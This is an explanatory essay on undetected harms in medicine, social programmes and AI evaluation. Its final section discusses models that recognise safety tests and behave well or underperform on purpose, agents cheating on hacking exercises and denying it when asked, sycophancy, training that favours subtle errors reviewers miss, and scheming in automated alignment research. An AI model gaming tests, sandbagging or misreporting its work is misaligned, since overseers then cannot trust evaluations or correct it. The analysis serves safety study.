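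Vaccinated girls had significantly less autism than unvaccinated girls, with a ratio of 0.79. This doesn't show that the vaccine protects girls, because checking this many subgroups is likely to produce a few false alarms in either direction. Parents who are already worried about a child's development may also delay vaccination, which would make the vaccine look better than it is. But such a bias could hide a harm in these data only if it cancelled the harm almost exactly in nearly every subgroup.

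### Paracetamol in pregnancy

Paracetamol (acetaminophen, or Tylenol, in the US) is the standard treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy, and about half of pregnant women take it. Several studies had found slightly more autism among the children of women who took it. But women take it for infections, migraines or chronic pain, and these conditions, or the genes that contribute to them, may themselves be related to autism.

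Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024), in *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability*, dealt with this by comparing siblings. Among 2.48 million children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019, autism was 1.05 times as common in those whose mothers had used paracetamol during pregnancy (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.08). The researchers then compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings share their parents, many of their genes and usually their home. In this comparison the ratio was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04), so the increase disappeared.

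The original 5% increase was proportionally the same as the invented pill's effect on deaths. It was statistically significant and came from one of the largest studies ever done on the question, but it seems to have reflected differences between families. As with advertising, a slight difference between the groups can outweigh an effect this small, however large the study is.

The question became political in September 2025, when President Trump told pregnant women to stop using paracetamol, citing a risk of autism. He offered no new evidence, according to CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD*, and fewer pregnant women took it afterwards. Shortly before, a review by Prada and colleagues had found that many studies reported a link, and it criticised the sibling comparisons. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* sets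 out the criticisms and the answers to them.

One criticism is that the Swedish records missed most of the use. Midwives had interviewed the women about their medicines but had not asked specifically about paracetamol, and only 7.5% of the pregnancies counted as exposed. Many children in the comparison group must therefore have been exposed as well, which makes any harm look smaller. If r is the true ratio and s is the share of the comparison group who were really exposed, then

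measured ratio = r ÷ (1 − s + s × r).

If half of the women took paracetamol, s is about 0.46, and a measured upper bound of 1.04 corresponds to a true one of about 1.08. But a woman who took the drug in one pregnancy probably took it in her others, so s is probably higher in the sibling comparison. If it is 0.75, the upper bound rises to 1.18. These corrected bounds may be too high, because the women in the records probably used more paracetamol than those who bought an occasional packet. Even so, the Swedish study is weaker evidence of safety than its narrow interval suggests.

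Prada and colleagues also argued that comparing siblings could remove a real effect if the biological mechanism runs in families. This argument is less persuasive. The comparison removes the influence of what siblings share, so it would not remove the effect of a drug that the mother took in only one of the pregnancies, unless the drug had a lasting effect on her.

Three more large studies followed in 2026. In Denmark, researchers followed 1.5 million children and found ratios of 1.03 in the whole population and 1.09 between siblings, neither significant. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) quotes their conclusion that an increase of more than 12% is unlikely. That 12% limit cannot come from the sibling comparison, because an estimate of 1.09 whose interval includes 1 must have an upper limit of about 1.19 or more. In Hong Kong, a sibling comparison gave a ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.91 to 1.11). Both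 studies counted only prescriptions, so they also missed women who bought the drug without one.

Researchers in Taiwan found a link among 2 million births that disappeared when they compared siblings. They then split the families by which child had been exposed. epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) reports that autism was 1.75 times as common in the exposed child if only the older sibling had been exposed, but 0.74 times as common if only the younger one had. A drug that causes autism should raise the risk in both cases. The pattern would make sense if older siblings were more likely to be diagnosed for some unrelated reason. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root cancels that bias if it is equally strong in both groups. The result is 1.14 for autism and 1.00 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).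 With so few families in each group, 1.14 is well within the range of chance. According to the journal's summary, published by Scimex, the split "prevents firm conclusions" from the sibling design.

Reviewers still disagree about how much uncertainty remains. WSOC TV's *New review finds no link between Tylenol, autism or ADHD* (2026) describes a review of seven earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies. The links to autism and ADHD were small overall and close to zero in the better research. Dolan (2026), in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*, reports the same pattern but adds that small associations remained in some analyses. Another meta-analysis found 18% higher odds of autism. In a letter to the journal, Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026) attributed this result to one number copied incorrectly from one of the studies.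 Some small studies measured the drug in umbilical cord blood or the baby's first stool instead of relying on memory or prescriptions, and they found stronger links. But *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty* warns that these studies had low statistical power and that their participants may not have been typical.

A large effect now looks very unlikely. Nobody can rule out a very small one, which would still matter because so many people take the drug. In Sweden about 1.3% of unexposed children had an autism diagnosis by the age of ten, so an 8% increase would mean about 1,100 extra diagnoses per million exposed children. The 8% is an upper bound under one assumption about missing data, and the best estimate is close to zero. But untreated fever can harm a pregnancy, and the alternative painkillers have known risks. The American specialists in high-risk pregnancy therefore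 kept paracetamol as the first choice in their June 2026 guidance, according to The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*. That seems right, even if the upper bound were somewhat higher.

### Counting false alarms and reversals

Six cases cannot show whether hidden harms or false alarms are more common. Two groups of researchers have tried to count how often each occurs.

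Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined the complaint that governments often regulate harmless things. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They concluded that only four were false alarms. One was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats. Packets sold in the United States had to carry a warning until 2000, by which time research had shown that the tumours arose in a way that does not apply to people. Another was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, which vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The other two were food irradiation and a disease of maize.

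In the other 84 cases, the risk turned out to be real, scientists were still arguing about it, no government had regulated it, or the complaint was about something else, such as a new risk that the regulation had created. Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

Their count shows that people who complain of false alarms often choose bad examples. But the 88 cases were a list of accusations, not a sample of regulations, so we can't conclude that only 4 in 88 regulations are unnecessary. The unresolved cases are also a problem. No study can show that a chemical does exactly no harm, so a needless rule against a harmless one may stay unresolved forever, especially if a ban ends the exposure that researchers would need to study. The vaccine scare also would not count as a regulatory false alarm in a country whose government kept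 recommending the vaccine, even if thousands of parents refused it.

In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than an older treatment or doing less, 138 (38%) confirmed it, and the other 79 were inconclusive.

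Researchers tend to test practices that they already doubt, rather than ones that seem obviously effective, such as setting a broken leg. A leading journal may also prefer surprising results. The 40% figure therefore can't be applied to medicine as a whole. The share of useless practices among those that nobody has tested could be much lower, or higher if they have escaped attention for bad reasons. A reversal is also not the same as a hidden harm. Many of the 146 practices only exposed patients to the cost and side effects of a useless treatment, while others, such as hormone therapy to prevent disease after the menopause, did serious damage.

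The count does show that doctors don't always abandon a practice that doesn't work. Whatever kinds of results the journal preferred to publish, 146 such practices had stayed in ordinary use until somebody tested them properly. The count also omits many cases, including CRASH, which appeared in a different journal, CAST, which came too early, and sleeping positions and petrol, which weren't the kind of thing the journal's trials tested.

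### The harms missing from every list

None of these lists can show how many hidden harms exist, because the number known depends on both how many exist and what fraction researchers discover. A list would have 16 entries if 20 harms existed and researchers discovered 80% of them, or if 400 existed and they discovered 4%. Adding more famous examples does not help a reader tell which is the case.

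The harms on the list are also not typical of the ones that are missing. Steroids raised the death rate by 18%, the heart drugs more than doubled it, and front sleeping roughly tripled the risk of SIDS. Lead did less damage to each child, but researchers could measure the lead in a tooth or a drop of blood and compare it with a test score. In each case, somebody recorded the outcome, some people had less exposure and could serve as a comparison, and someone was willing to pay for a study or combine earlier ones. If any of these conditions is absent, a harm is likely to be missing from the list, whatever its total size.

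Someone who cites thalidomide, lead and CAST to argue that a new product is probably harmful has chosen suspicions that turned out to be right, just as someone who cites vaccines and saccharin to argue that it is probably safe has chosen ones that turned out to be wrong. Most products in daily use belong in neither group, because researchers have never checked them for small effects on common outcomes.

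A fair count would need the same kind of test as Wentworth's claim about household goods. Researchers would pick widely used treatments or products at random and run a study of each, large enough to detect a harm of a stated size. Even then, they would miss smaller harms.

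## Do social programmes that seem to help sometimes do harm?

Mentoring, preschool and housing vouchers can do unnoticed harm, as drugs can, and they are often harder to evaluate because their effects may take decades to appear. They also tend to be popular, and participants know how they were treated but not how their lives would have gone otherwise. In a few cases, researchers have used a coin toss or a lottery to create a comparison group, then followed both participants and non-participants for years.

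### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In 1935 the Harvard physician Richard Clarke Cabot began planning a programme to keep boys in two working-class cities near Boston out of trouble. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, it was the first randomised controlled experiment in criminology. Staff matched 650 boys in pairs by age, family and temperament, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. From 1939, a counsellor visited each boy chosen for help about twice a month, for an average of five and a half years. The counsellors tutored the boys, took them on trips, sent some to summer camp and advised their parents. The other boys received no special services.

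The war forced the staff to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and to end the programme in 1945. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. Gottfredson (2010) reports in *Deviancy training* that the first evaluators still expected benefits to appear as the boys matured.

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in 1975 and 1976, when they were about 45. Two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them, for example by keeping them out of trouble. But official records showed equal numbers of convicted men in the two groups, and on the measures where the groups differed, the treated men had done worse.

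| Outcome | Treated men | Comparison men |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% |
| White-collar or professional job | 29% | 43% |
| Treatment for alcoholism, from records | 7% | 8% |
| Death by the time of the follow-up | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Among the men who had died, the treated men had died six years earlier on average than the untreated men. Treated men also reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness. The two groups did not differ in general life satisfaction, political views or use of leisure time.

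This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Fewer than half of the men returned the questionnaire, so the figures on jobs come from only 113 treated and 122 untreated men. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, and chance alone would make a few of them differ. Chance would be less likely to make all the differences go against the programme, but the outcomes are not independent, since a man who drinks heavily is also more likely to fall ill and lose a good job.

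The 1942 cut may also have biased the comparison. Gottfredson explains that the staff dropped treated boys who seemed to need little help, along with their matches. Because the matches had not been chosen for doing well, the boys left in the programme were more troubled than those left in the comparison group. On 19 of 20 characteristics measured beforehand, the remaining comparison boys were slightly better off, though none of the differences was significant.

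Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, followed the men until the end of 2017, by which time at least 446 of the 506 had died. They found no significant difference in deaths and suggested that the harm McCord saw in middle age had not persisted. That conclusion is too reassuring, because once nearly everyone has died, the share who have died can hardly differ between the groups, whatever the programme did. The timing of the deaths is more informative. The treated men died at 1.18 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.41), which is compatible with no harm but also with a death rate 40% higher.

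### How could mentoring backfire?

McCord first proposed four explanations. The counsellors' values may have clashed with those the boys grew up with. The boys may have come to depend on help that then stopped, or to see themselves as needing help. Or the programme may have raised hopes that were later disappointed. She tested these ideas against the questionnaires and found some support only for the last, because the treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages.

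She later came to suspect the summer camps. *When interventions harm*, which she published with Thomas Dishion and François Poulin in 1999, proposes that the cause was "deviancy training", in which teenagers reward each other with laughter and attention for talking about breaking rules. Boys who went to camp once did no worse than their matches. For boys who went more than once, bad outcomes outnumbered those of their matches by about ten to one. However, the boys who went back to camp were not chosen at random, and the counsellors may have sent those who were already getting into trouble.

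Gottfredson and her colleagues looked for deviancy training by observing after-school programmes. They found that it happens, mostly during loosely organised activities, and that having more adults present did not prevent it. It is less clear whether it does lasting damage. Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, cite critics who point out that a programme can account for only a fraction of the bad influence that such teenagers meet in everyday life.

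### Prison visits

"Scared Straight" programmes take teenagers to a prison, where inmates try to frighten them away from crime by describing life inside. In *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (2013), Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine American experiments with 946 young people and concluded that the visits did more harm than doing nothing.

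The result did not depend on any one doubtful study. The 2022 edition, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, found that the odds of offending were 1.47 to 1.96 times as high for teenagers who visited a prison as for those who did not, depending on which of the weaker experiments the reviewers left out. If 30% of similar teenagers would have offended without a visit, 39 to 46% would have offended after one. The evidence is old, though. *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary for practitioners, notes that the last trial took place in 1983, that the follow-up lasted 3 to 24 months, and that nobody knows why the visits increase crime.

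Of the seven experiments that Welsh and Rocque counted, only two found a statistically significant harm. The other five found no significant effect in either direction, so an official who read the studies one at a time would usually have concluded that there was no evidence of harm. The harm became clear when the reviewers pooled the data.

### How often does crime prevention backfire?

Welsh and Rocque looked for harmful effects in 15 systematic reviews, which covered 574 studies of programmes for individuals, from parent training to boot camps. Of the 645 effects on crime that the studies reported, 232 (36%) were beneficial, 391 (61%) were not significant, and 22 (3.4%) were harmful. Boot camps had a relatively poor record, with 5 harmful results in 32 studies, while mentoring had none in 20.

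The 3.4% could be too high. If none of the programmes had any effect, about 2.5% of the results, or 16 of the 645, would still appear harmful in a test at the 5% level. Welsh and Rocque acknowledge that they can't rule out chance where only a few studies of a programme found harm. Only three of the 22 harmful results came from randomised experiments, so in the other 19 the treated group may have been more inclined to crime from the start.

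It could also be too low. As the prison visits show, a harmful programme can produce a result that is not statistically significant. Most evaluations of crime prevention follow people for only 6 or 12 months, and a follow-up that short would have found nothing in Cambridge and Somerville. Researchers may also be reluctant to publish bad news. About two-thirds of the harmful results came from dissertations and unpublished government reports, which many evidence reviews would have missed.

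### Preschool in Tennessee

Much of the enthusiasm for public preschool comes from two small American experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, in which intensive teaching for very poor children led to more education and higher earnings decades later. Tennessee introduced a much larger statewide programme in 2005. It gives more than 18,000 four-year-olds from low-income families a school year of full-day classes with a licensed teacher.

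Many sites in Tennessee's Voluntary Prekindergarten Program had more applicants than places, so researchers could compare children who were randomly offered a place with children who were not. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of them. At the end of the preschool year, the children who had attended were clearly ahead, especially in early reading skills. A separate study of 155 classrooms, *Impact of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* (Pion and Lipsey, 2022), also found gains at the start of kindergarten. A parent or teacher judging the programme at that point would have been right to think the children had learned something.

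The lead had mostly disappeared a year later. By third grade, when the children were about nine, those who had won a place were behind in mathematics and science, and by sixth grade they were further behind.

| Sixth-grade outcome | Offered a place | Not offered a place |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 317.1 | 323.6 |
| English score | 321.2 | 325.0 |
| In special education | 11.7% | 8.4% |
| Any recorded breach of school rules | 23.1% | 18.5% |
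| Any serious offence, such as fighting | 13.7% | 10.9% |

These differences understate the effect of attending, because 13% of the children with an offer did not take it up and 34% of the others got in anyway. The standard correction is

effect of attending = effect of an offer ÷ (share attending with an offer − share attending without one).

In mathematics, the offer lowered scores by 0.18 standard deviations, so attending lowered them by about 0.18 ÷ (0.87 − 0.34), or a third of a standard deviation. That would move a child from the middle of the group to about the 37th percentile. Few parents could notice such a loss six or seven years after preschool, and even fewer would blame preschool for it. But if the results are typical of the state, about 1,600 more children from each year's intake will have broken a school rule by the end of sixth grade.

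Defenders of preschool suggested that Tennessee's programme was simply bad. *Impact of Pre-K Programs on Academic Outcomes*, a study of Louisiana's programme, notes that nobody has offered definitive evidence for this. Durkin and colleagues reply that Tennessee met nine of the ten quality standards then in use, and that its early gains compared well with those in more than a dozen other states. This is a good but incomplete answer, because the standards cover things like class size and teachers' qualifications, and experts disagree about which features matter. The children in the trial attended between 2009 and 2011, and Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that a 2016 law was meant to raise the programme's quality, so today's classes may be better.

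The result also depends on what the other children were doing. In a subsample whose parents gave interviews, 63% of the children who did not attend stayed at home with a parent, relative or other carer, and about a third went to another preschool or childcare centre. The trial therefore shows that Tennessee's classes were worse for these children than the mix of alternatives their families found. It doesn't show that the classes would be worse than neglect or no care at all.

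Some of the findings are less secure than the test scores. Data for each outcome were missing for between 10 and 13% of the children. When the researchers filled the gaps with estimates, the test results barely changed, but the differences in special education and serious offences shrank and were no longer significant. Even the original difference in special education may not mean that more children had problems. Preschool gave schools an extra year to identify learning difficulties, and children labelled as having one usually keep the label for several years.

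It is easier to explain why the early gains faded than why they reversed. Preschools mostly taught skills with a natural limit, such as naming the 26 letters of the alphabet, and other children soon learned these in kindergarten. To explain the reversal, Durkin and colleagues speculate that adults have to control a class of 20 four-year-olds so closely that the children get less practice controlling themselves. Other studies have linked early group care to more aggression or impulsiveness, but this explanation is still a guess.

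### Preschool in Boston

Boston also used random numbers to allocate preschool places, and the children who applied are now old enough to have gone to college. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, followed 4,215 children who applied between 1997 and 2003 and whose admission depended on a random tie-breaker. Preschool had no detectable effect on their state test scores at any point from third to tenth grade. Judged on those scores alone, the programme would have looked like a waste of money.

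But attending preschool in Boston raised the share of students who went to college on time from 46% to 54%. It also raised high school graduation by 6 percentage points and reduced suspensions and juvenile imprisonment. The effects were generally larger for boys. As with the harm in Tennessee, these benefits became apparent only years later.

The two programmes had opposite effects on behaviour, so Tennessee's children may not do well in the end as Boston's did. Parag Pathak, one of the Boston researchers, told MIT News that behaviour is relevant to whether people go to college. If Boston's children benefited because their behaviour improved, Tennessee's are more likely to lose than gain. The Tennessee children reached the usual age for starting college in 2023 and 2024, so researchers could now test this prediction with enrolment records.

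The same programme can also have different effects at different times. Durkin and colleagues describe research comparing siblings who attended Head Start, the federal preschool programme, with siblings who did not. Among people born between 1976 and 1986, those who attended did better as adults, even though their lead in test scores had faded. A later analysis followed the same people for longer and found smaller benefits, and among more recent children the effects were mostly negative. Siblings were not randomly assigned, so part of the change may reflect which child a family chose to send. It may also reflect improvements in the alternatives to Head Start.

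### Moving to a better neighbourhood

An average can hide effects on particular groups and effects that appear late. In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, which began in 1994, about 4,600 families in public housing in five American cities entered a lottery. Some won vouchers that they could use only in low-poverty neighbourhoods. After 10 to 15 years, researchers found that adults who moved were healthier and happier but earned no more, and their children did no better at school.

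Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Children who moved with a voucher before the age of 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families had not won one, and were more likely to have gone to college. Those who were 13 or older at the time of the lottery seemed to earn somewhat less than their counterparts, perhaps because the move disrupted their friendships and schooling.

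Earlier studies had missed the gain partly because the oldest children reached working age first. The loss among teenagers was not statistically significant, so it is much less certain than the gain among younger children. Splitting a sample into subgroups can also produce false findings, but the researchers had a reason to split by age, because their separate work on millions of families had suggested that the benefit grows with each year a child spends in a better area.

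### Why late effects go unmeasured

Studies like these are rare, mainly because they take so long. The economist David Deming, whom Gray-Lobe and colleagues quote, estimated that researchers must wait "at least 15-20 years" to evaluate a programme for young children, unless they know how short-term results predict long-term ones. Few grants or political careers last that long. Cabot died in 1939, the year his programme began, so he never saw its results.

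Organisers often ask participants or staff whether a programme worked. Gottfredson evaluated a project in seven schools in Charleston, South Carolina, in the early 1980s. Between 62 and 94% of the teachers in each school said it had improved discipline, and at least 80% said it had improved achievement. Part of the project gave extra counselling and tutoring to randomly chosen students at risk of problems. These students were more likely than the others to move up to the next grade, but they also reported more drug use. In one school, 30% of them dropped out, compared with 17% of the comparison group.

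The teachers may have been right if they were thinking of the changes the project made for everyone in the schools, which seemed to reduce misbehaviour. But they could not see what would have happened to the counselled students without counselling. The men who told McCord that the programme she studied had helped them also could not see how their lives would have gone without it. A satisfaction survey is useful for learning whether people found a programme pleasant or respectful, but it provides little evidence of the programme's effect on their lives twenty years later.

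Records also get lost. When Tennessee changed its state test in 2015–16, the new system broke down so badly that one of the trial's two year groups has no fourth-grade scores and the other no fifth-grade scores. Boston's researchers were luckier, because the school district had kept its lottery numbers and a national database recorded who went to college.

Even a study with good records may be too small to detect harm. With 253 men in each group, the Cambridge-Somerville study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large, such as a rise in convictions from 30% to 42%. This problem is common. In *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, John Ioannidis, T. D. Stanley and Hristos Doucouliagos (2017) examined about 6,700 studies on 159 topics and found that the typical study had at most an 18% chance of detecting a real effect.

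A study with 18% power misses more than four out of five real effects and exaggerates the ones it finds. At that power, the true effect is about 1.04 standard errors, but an estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Any significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least about 1.9 times the true effect. Ioannidis and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the effects reported in economics were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two. Policymakers who read only significant results may overestimate a programme's benefits and never hear about its harms.

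### Rossi's iron law

In 1987 the American sociologist Peter Rossi summed up two decades of programme evaluations in his "iron law", which holds that the expected net effect of any large social programme is zero. His "stainless steel law" was that the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect. He admitted that his laws were slightly exaggerated.

Taken literally, the iron law does not fit the crime-prevention studies, in which beneficial results outnumbered harmful ones by more than ten to one. But most of those programmes were small, and unpublished studies and weak comparisons may have made them look better than they were. The two preschool trials are a fairer test because both programmes were large and used random assignment. The law would have seemed right in Boston as long as researchers looked only at test scores, and in Tennessee at the end of kindergarten. Later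 results contradicted it in both places, showing benefits in Boston and harm in Tennessee.

So the law may hold partly because evaluators measure averages after a few years. A measured effect of zero can mean that a programme did nothing, that its effect has not arrived yet, or that some people gained while others lost, as may have happened with the housing vouchers. These possibilities call for different decisions. If a programme is useless, closing it saves money, but closing Boston's preschools would have kept some children out of college.

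If the law is roughly right and some programmes clearly help, others must make people worse off for the average effect to be near zero. Good intentions and grateful participants are therefore weak evidence that a new programme is safe. When a programme has more applicants than places, a lottery is a fair way to choose between them and costs almost nothing. If officials keep the list of winners and losers, researchers can look them up twenty years later.

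## Does an AI system that passes its tests do no harm?

Tennessee's preschools looked good at the end of the first year, and researchers found the harm only by following a comparison group for years. Most AI evaluations end before the system has any users and have no comparison group of people. Testers record what the system does when given a task, and have to infer whether it will leave people better or worse off.

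### What a pre-release test samples

Developers publish long reports on these tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether one of the company's language models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, break into computers or manipulate people. It also covers how well the safeguards resist attempts to get around them, and whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has similar chapters on biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and on whether the models could improve AI systems.

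Many of these harms are large and concentrated, so it makes sense to test for them first. But a model that cannot help someone build a weapon may still waste a little of each user's time or give slightly worse advice to a billion users, and a weapons test provides no evidence about either effect.

*Measuring What Matters* found 791 measures in academic papers up to early 2024, and only 25% of them assessed how people interact with a system's outputs. Few covered interactions between the parts of a system, although safety engineers have long known that a system can do harm even when every part works as designed. For example, a model might summarise patients' records accurately but put allergies in the last line, while the hospital's software displays only the first three lines. Someone who tested each separately would find nothing wrong.

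Real users also argue, rephrase and come back the next day, while many tests score a single answer to a single question. This matters for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), each further turn in a conversation gives the model another chance to move towards what the user seems to want. Even a request to reconsider can make it abandon a correct answer, apparently because it treats the request as a sign that the answer was wrong. A single-question test would miss this, and so would an overseer who checks a model's work by asking whether it is sure. Such tests are even less able to measure the effects of months of use.

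### When the system recognises the test

A dangerous language model can get the same result as a safe one on a safety test if it detects the test and behaves well only for that reason. Its training data may include descriptions of safety tests, and the test scenario can contain clues, such as an oddly convenient temptation. Similarly, drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so the camera's records are poor evidence of how fast they drive elsewhere.

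The rule of three, which gives an upper bound when no test has ended badly, shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in ordinary use, recognises a share q of the tests, and always behaves well in those. Each test then catches it with probability p × (1 − q), and after n clean tests the 95% upper bound is

p ≈ 3 ÷ [n × (1 − q)].

If a model passes 10,000 tests and recognises none of them as tests, the upper bound on its rate of harm is 3 in 10,000. The bound rises to 3 in 1,000 if the model recognises 90% of the tests, and to 3 in 100 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, more tests of the same kind cannot lower the bound. Testers usually do not know what share of the tests the model recognises, so they cannot simply correct for it.

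A model that recognises a test can also distort measurements of its ability by doing worse on purpose. Google's report has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where a model that underperformed would look safer than it is. But recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. It could also make the model look more dangerous than it is, because the model might do things in an apparent exercise that it would refuse to do on a real company's network. Testers can learn more by comparing its behaviour in realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task, and then comparing that behaviour with records of real use.

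A model can also pass a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. This is a particular problem with *agents*, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, warns that agents can use these tools to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. On average the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes, the pass rate was 26.1%.

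Earlier audits of a set of hacking exercises had found much less cheating, in 0.3% of all records in one case and 3.4% of successful runs in another. Newer models may cheat more, but the earlier auditors may also have missed cases. NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, acknowledged that its search tool could have missed some. Auditors can't rely on asking the models instead, because models may not admit to cheating. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

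Cheating on a test of a dangerous skill makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. But a model that cheats on a test of whether it can do useful work reliably looks safer than it is, and people will trust it with work it cannot do.

### Filtering and optimisation

Reviewers can find some errors more easily than others. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports, of which 50 contain an obvious error and another 50 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they miss 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. This halves the number of errors, but 90% of those left are subtle.

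This is *filtering*, and it does no harm, because it leaves fewer errors of both kinds. Nearly all the remaining errors may be subtle, but that does not show that review made the system more deceptive.

*Optimisation pressure* means selection or training that rewards whatever scores well with the evaluator, whether or not it is good. Suppose the developers now train the system to pass review, and the 100 faulty reports are on tasks it cannot do correctly. A report with a subtle error passes nine times as often as one with an obvious error, so the training favours subtle errors. In the extreme case, all 100 reports end up with subtle errors.

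| | Obvious errors that reach users | Subtle errors that reach users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Review | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Review, after training to pass it | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The pass rate for these 100 reports has risen from 50% to 90%, which the developers could easily mistake for progress. Users may even be worse off than if there had been no review, because they could have spotted many of the 50 obvious errors themselves.

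If the system can learn to do the tasks correctly, training may improve it instead. A simple model of training shows what this depends on. Suppose that in each round the system's use of every kind of report grows or shrinks in proportion to how often that kind passes. After t rounds,

subtle errors ÷ correct reports = starting ratio × (pass rate of subtle errors ÷ pass rate of correct reports)ᵗ.

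The starting ratio is 50 to 900. If correct reports always pass and subtle errors pass 90% of the time, then after 20 rounds fewer than 1% of the reports contain a subtle error. But correct reports may be less convincing, for example because they admit doubt or reach an unwelcome conclusion. If only 80% of them pass, 37% of the reports contain a subtle error after 20 rounds. The same reviewers, with the same 10% chance of catching a subtle error, can therefore improve the system or make it much worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar problem in real training. It gives conditions under which a tilt in people's preferences leads a model to agree with users too readily. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings.)

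### Wentworth's missing limit

People would notice a disaster in an ordinary industry, which limits how much harm can stay hidden there, but Wentworth expects far more capable AI systems to remove that limit. He argues in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* that people sometimes rate bad outcomes as good, so training on their ratings rewards some bad outcomes. A more capable system finds more of these outcomes, and it improves appearances instead of reality wherever that earns a better rating. Wentworth describes the extreme case as "a world designed to look amazing, but with nothing behind the facade".

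The argument from obviousness assumes that people would notice any harm above a certain size. An air conditioner company can do little to raise that threshold, but a system that learns what people overlook could keep raising it. Christiano agreed in his reply that people could paper over alignment problems instead of fixing them, even if they had a long time to experiment.

Wentworth does not show that the limit would disappear altogether. A system that earns high ratings for its medical advice does not automatically influence death certificates, and people who follow dangerous advice will still fall ill. Large harms remain visible as long as people keep and check some measurements that the system cannot affect. His extreme case therefore requires that the system also control most of what people see, or that people stop checking. Smaller harms, such as a slightly higher death rate, can go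 unnoticed without any effort to hide them.

### Research that people cannot judge

One plan for making very capable AI systems safe is to have AI agents do the research. Each generation of agents would study the next, and researchers would combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The authors work at AISI, and their argument has four steps:

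1. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed. (Recognising a bus in a photograph has no written standard either, but people are good at it.)
2. Safety estimates depend on such tasks. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and judge how much it proves.
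3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgement will make mistakes that people do not notice.
4. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Physicists gave up the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light waves, after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. But an overconfident safety estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

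Human researchers also make mistakes that nobody notices, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' mistakes could be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training tend to be wrong about the same things. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully. Eventually, their arguments may rest on concepts that people cannot understand.

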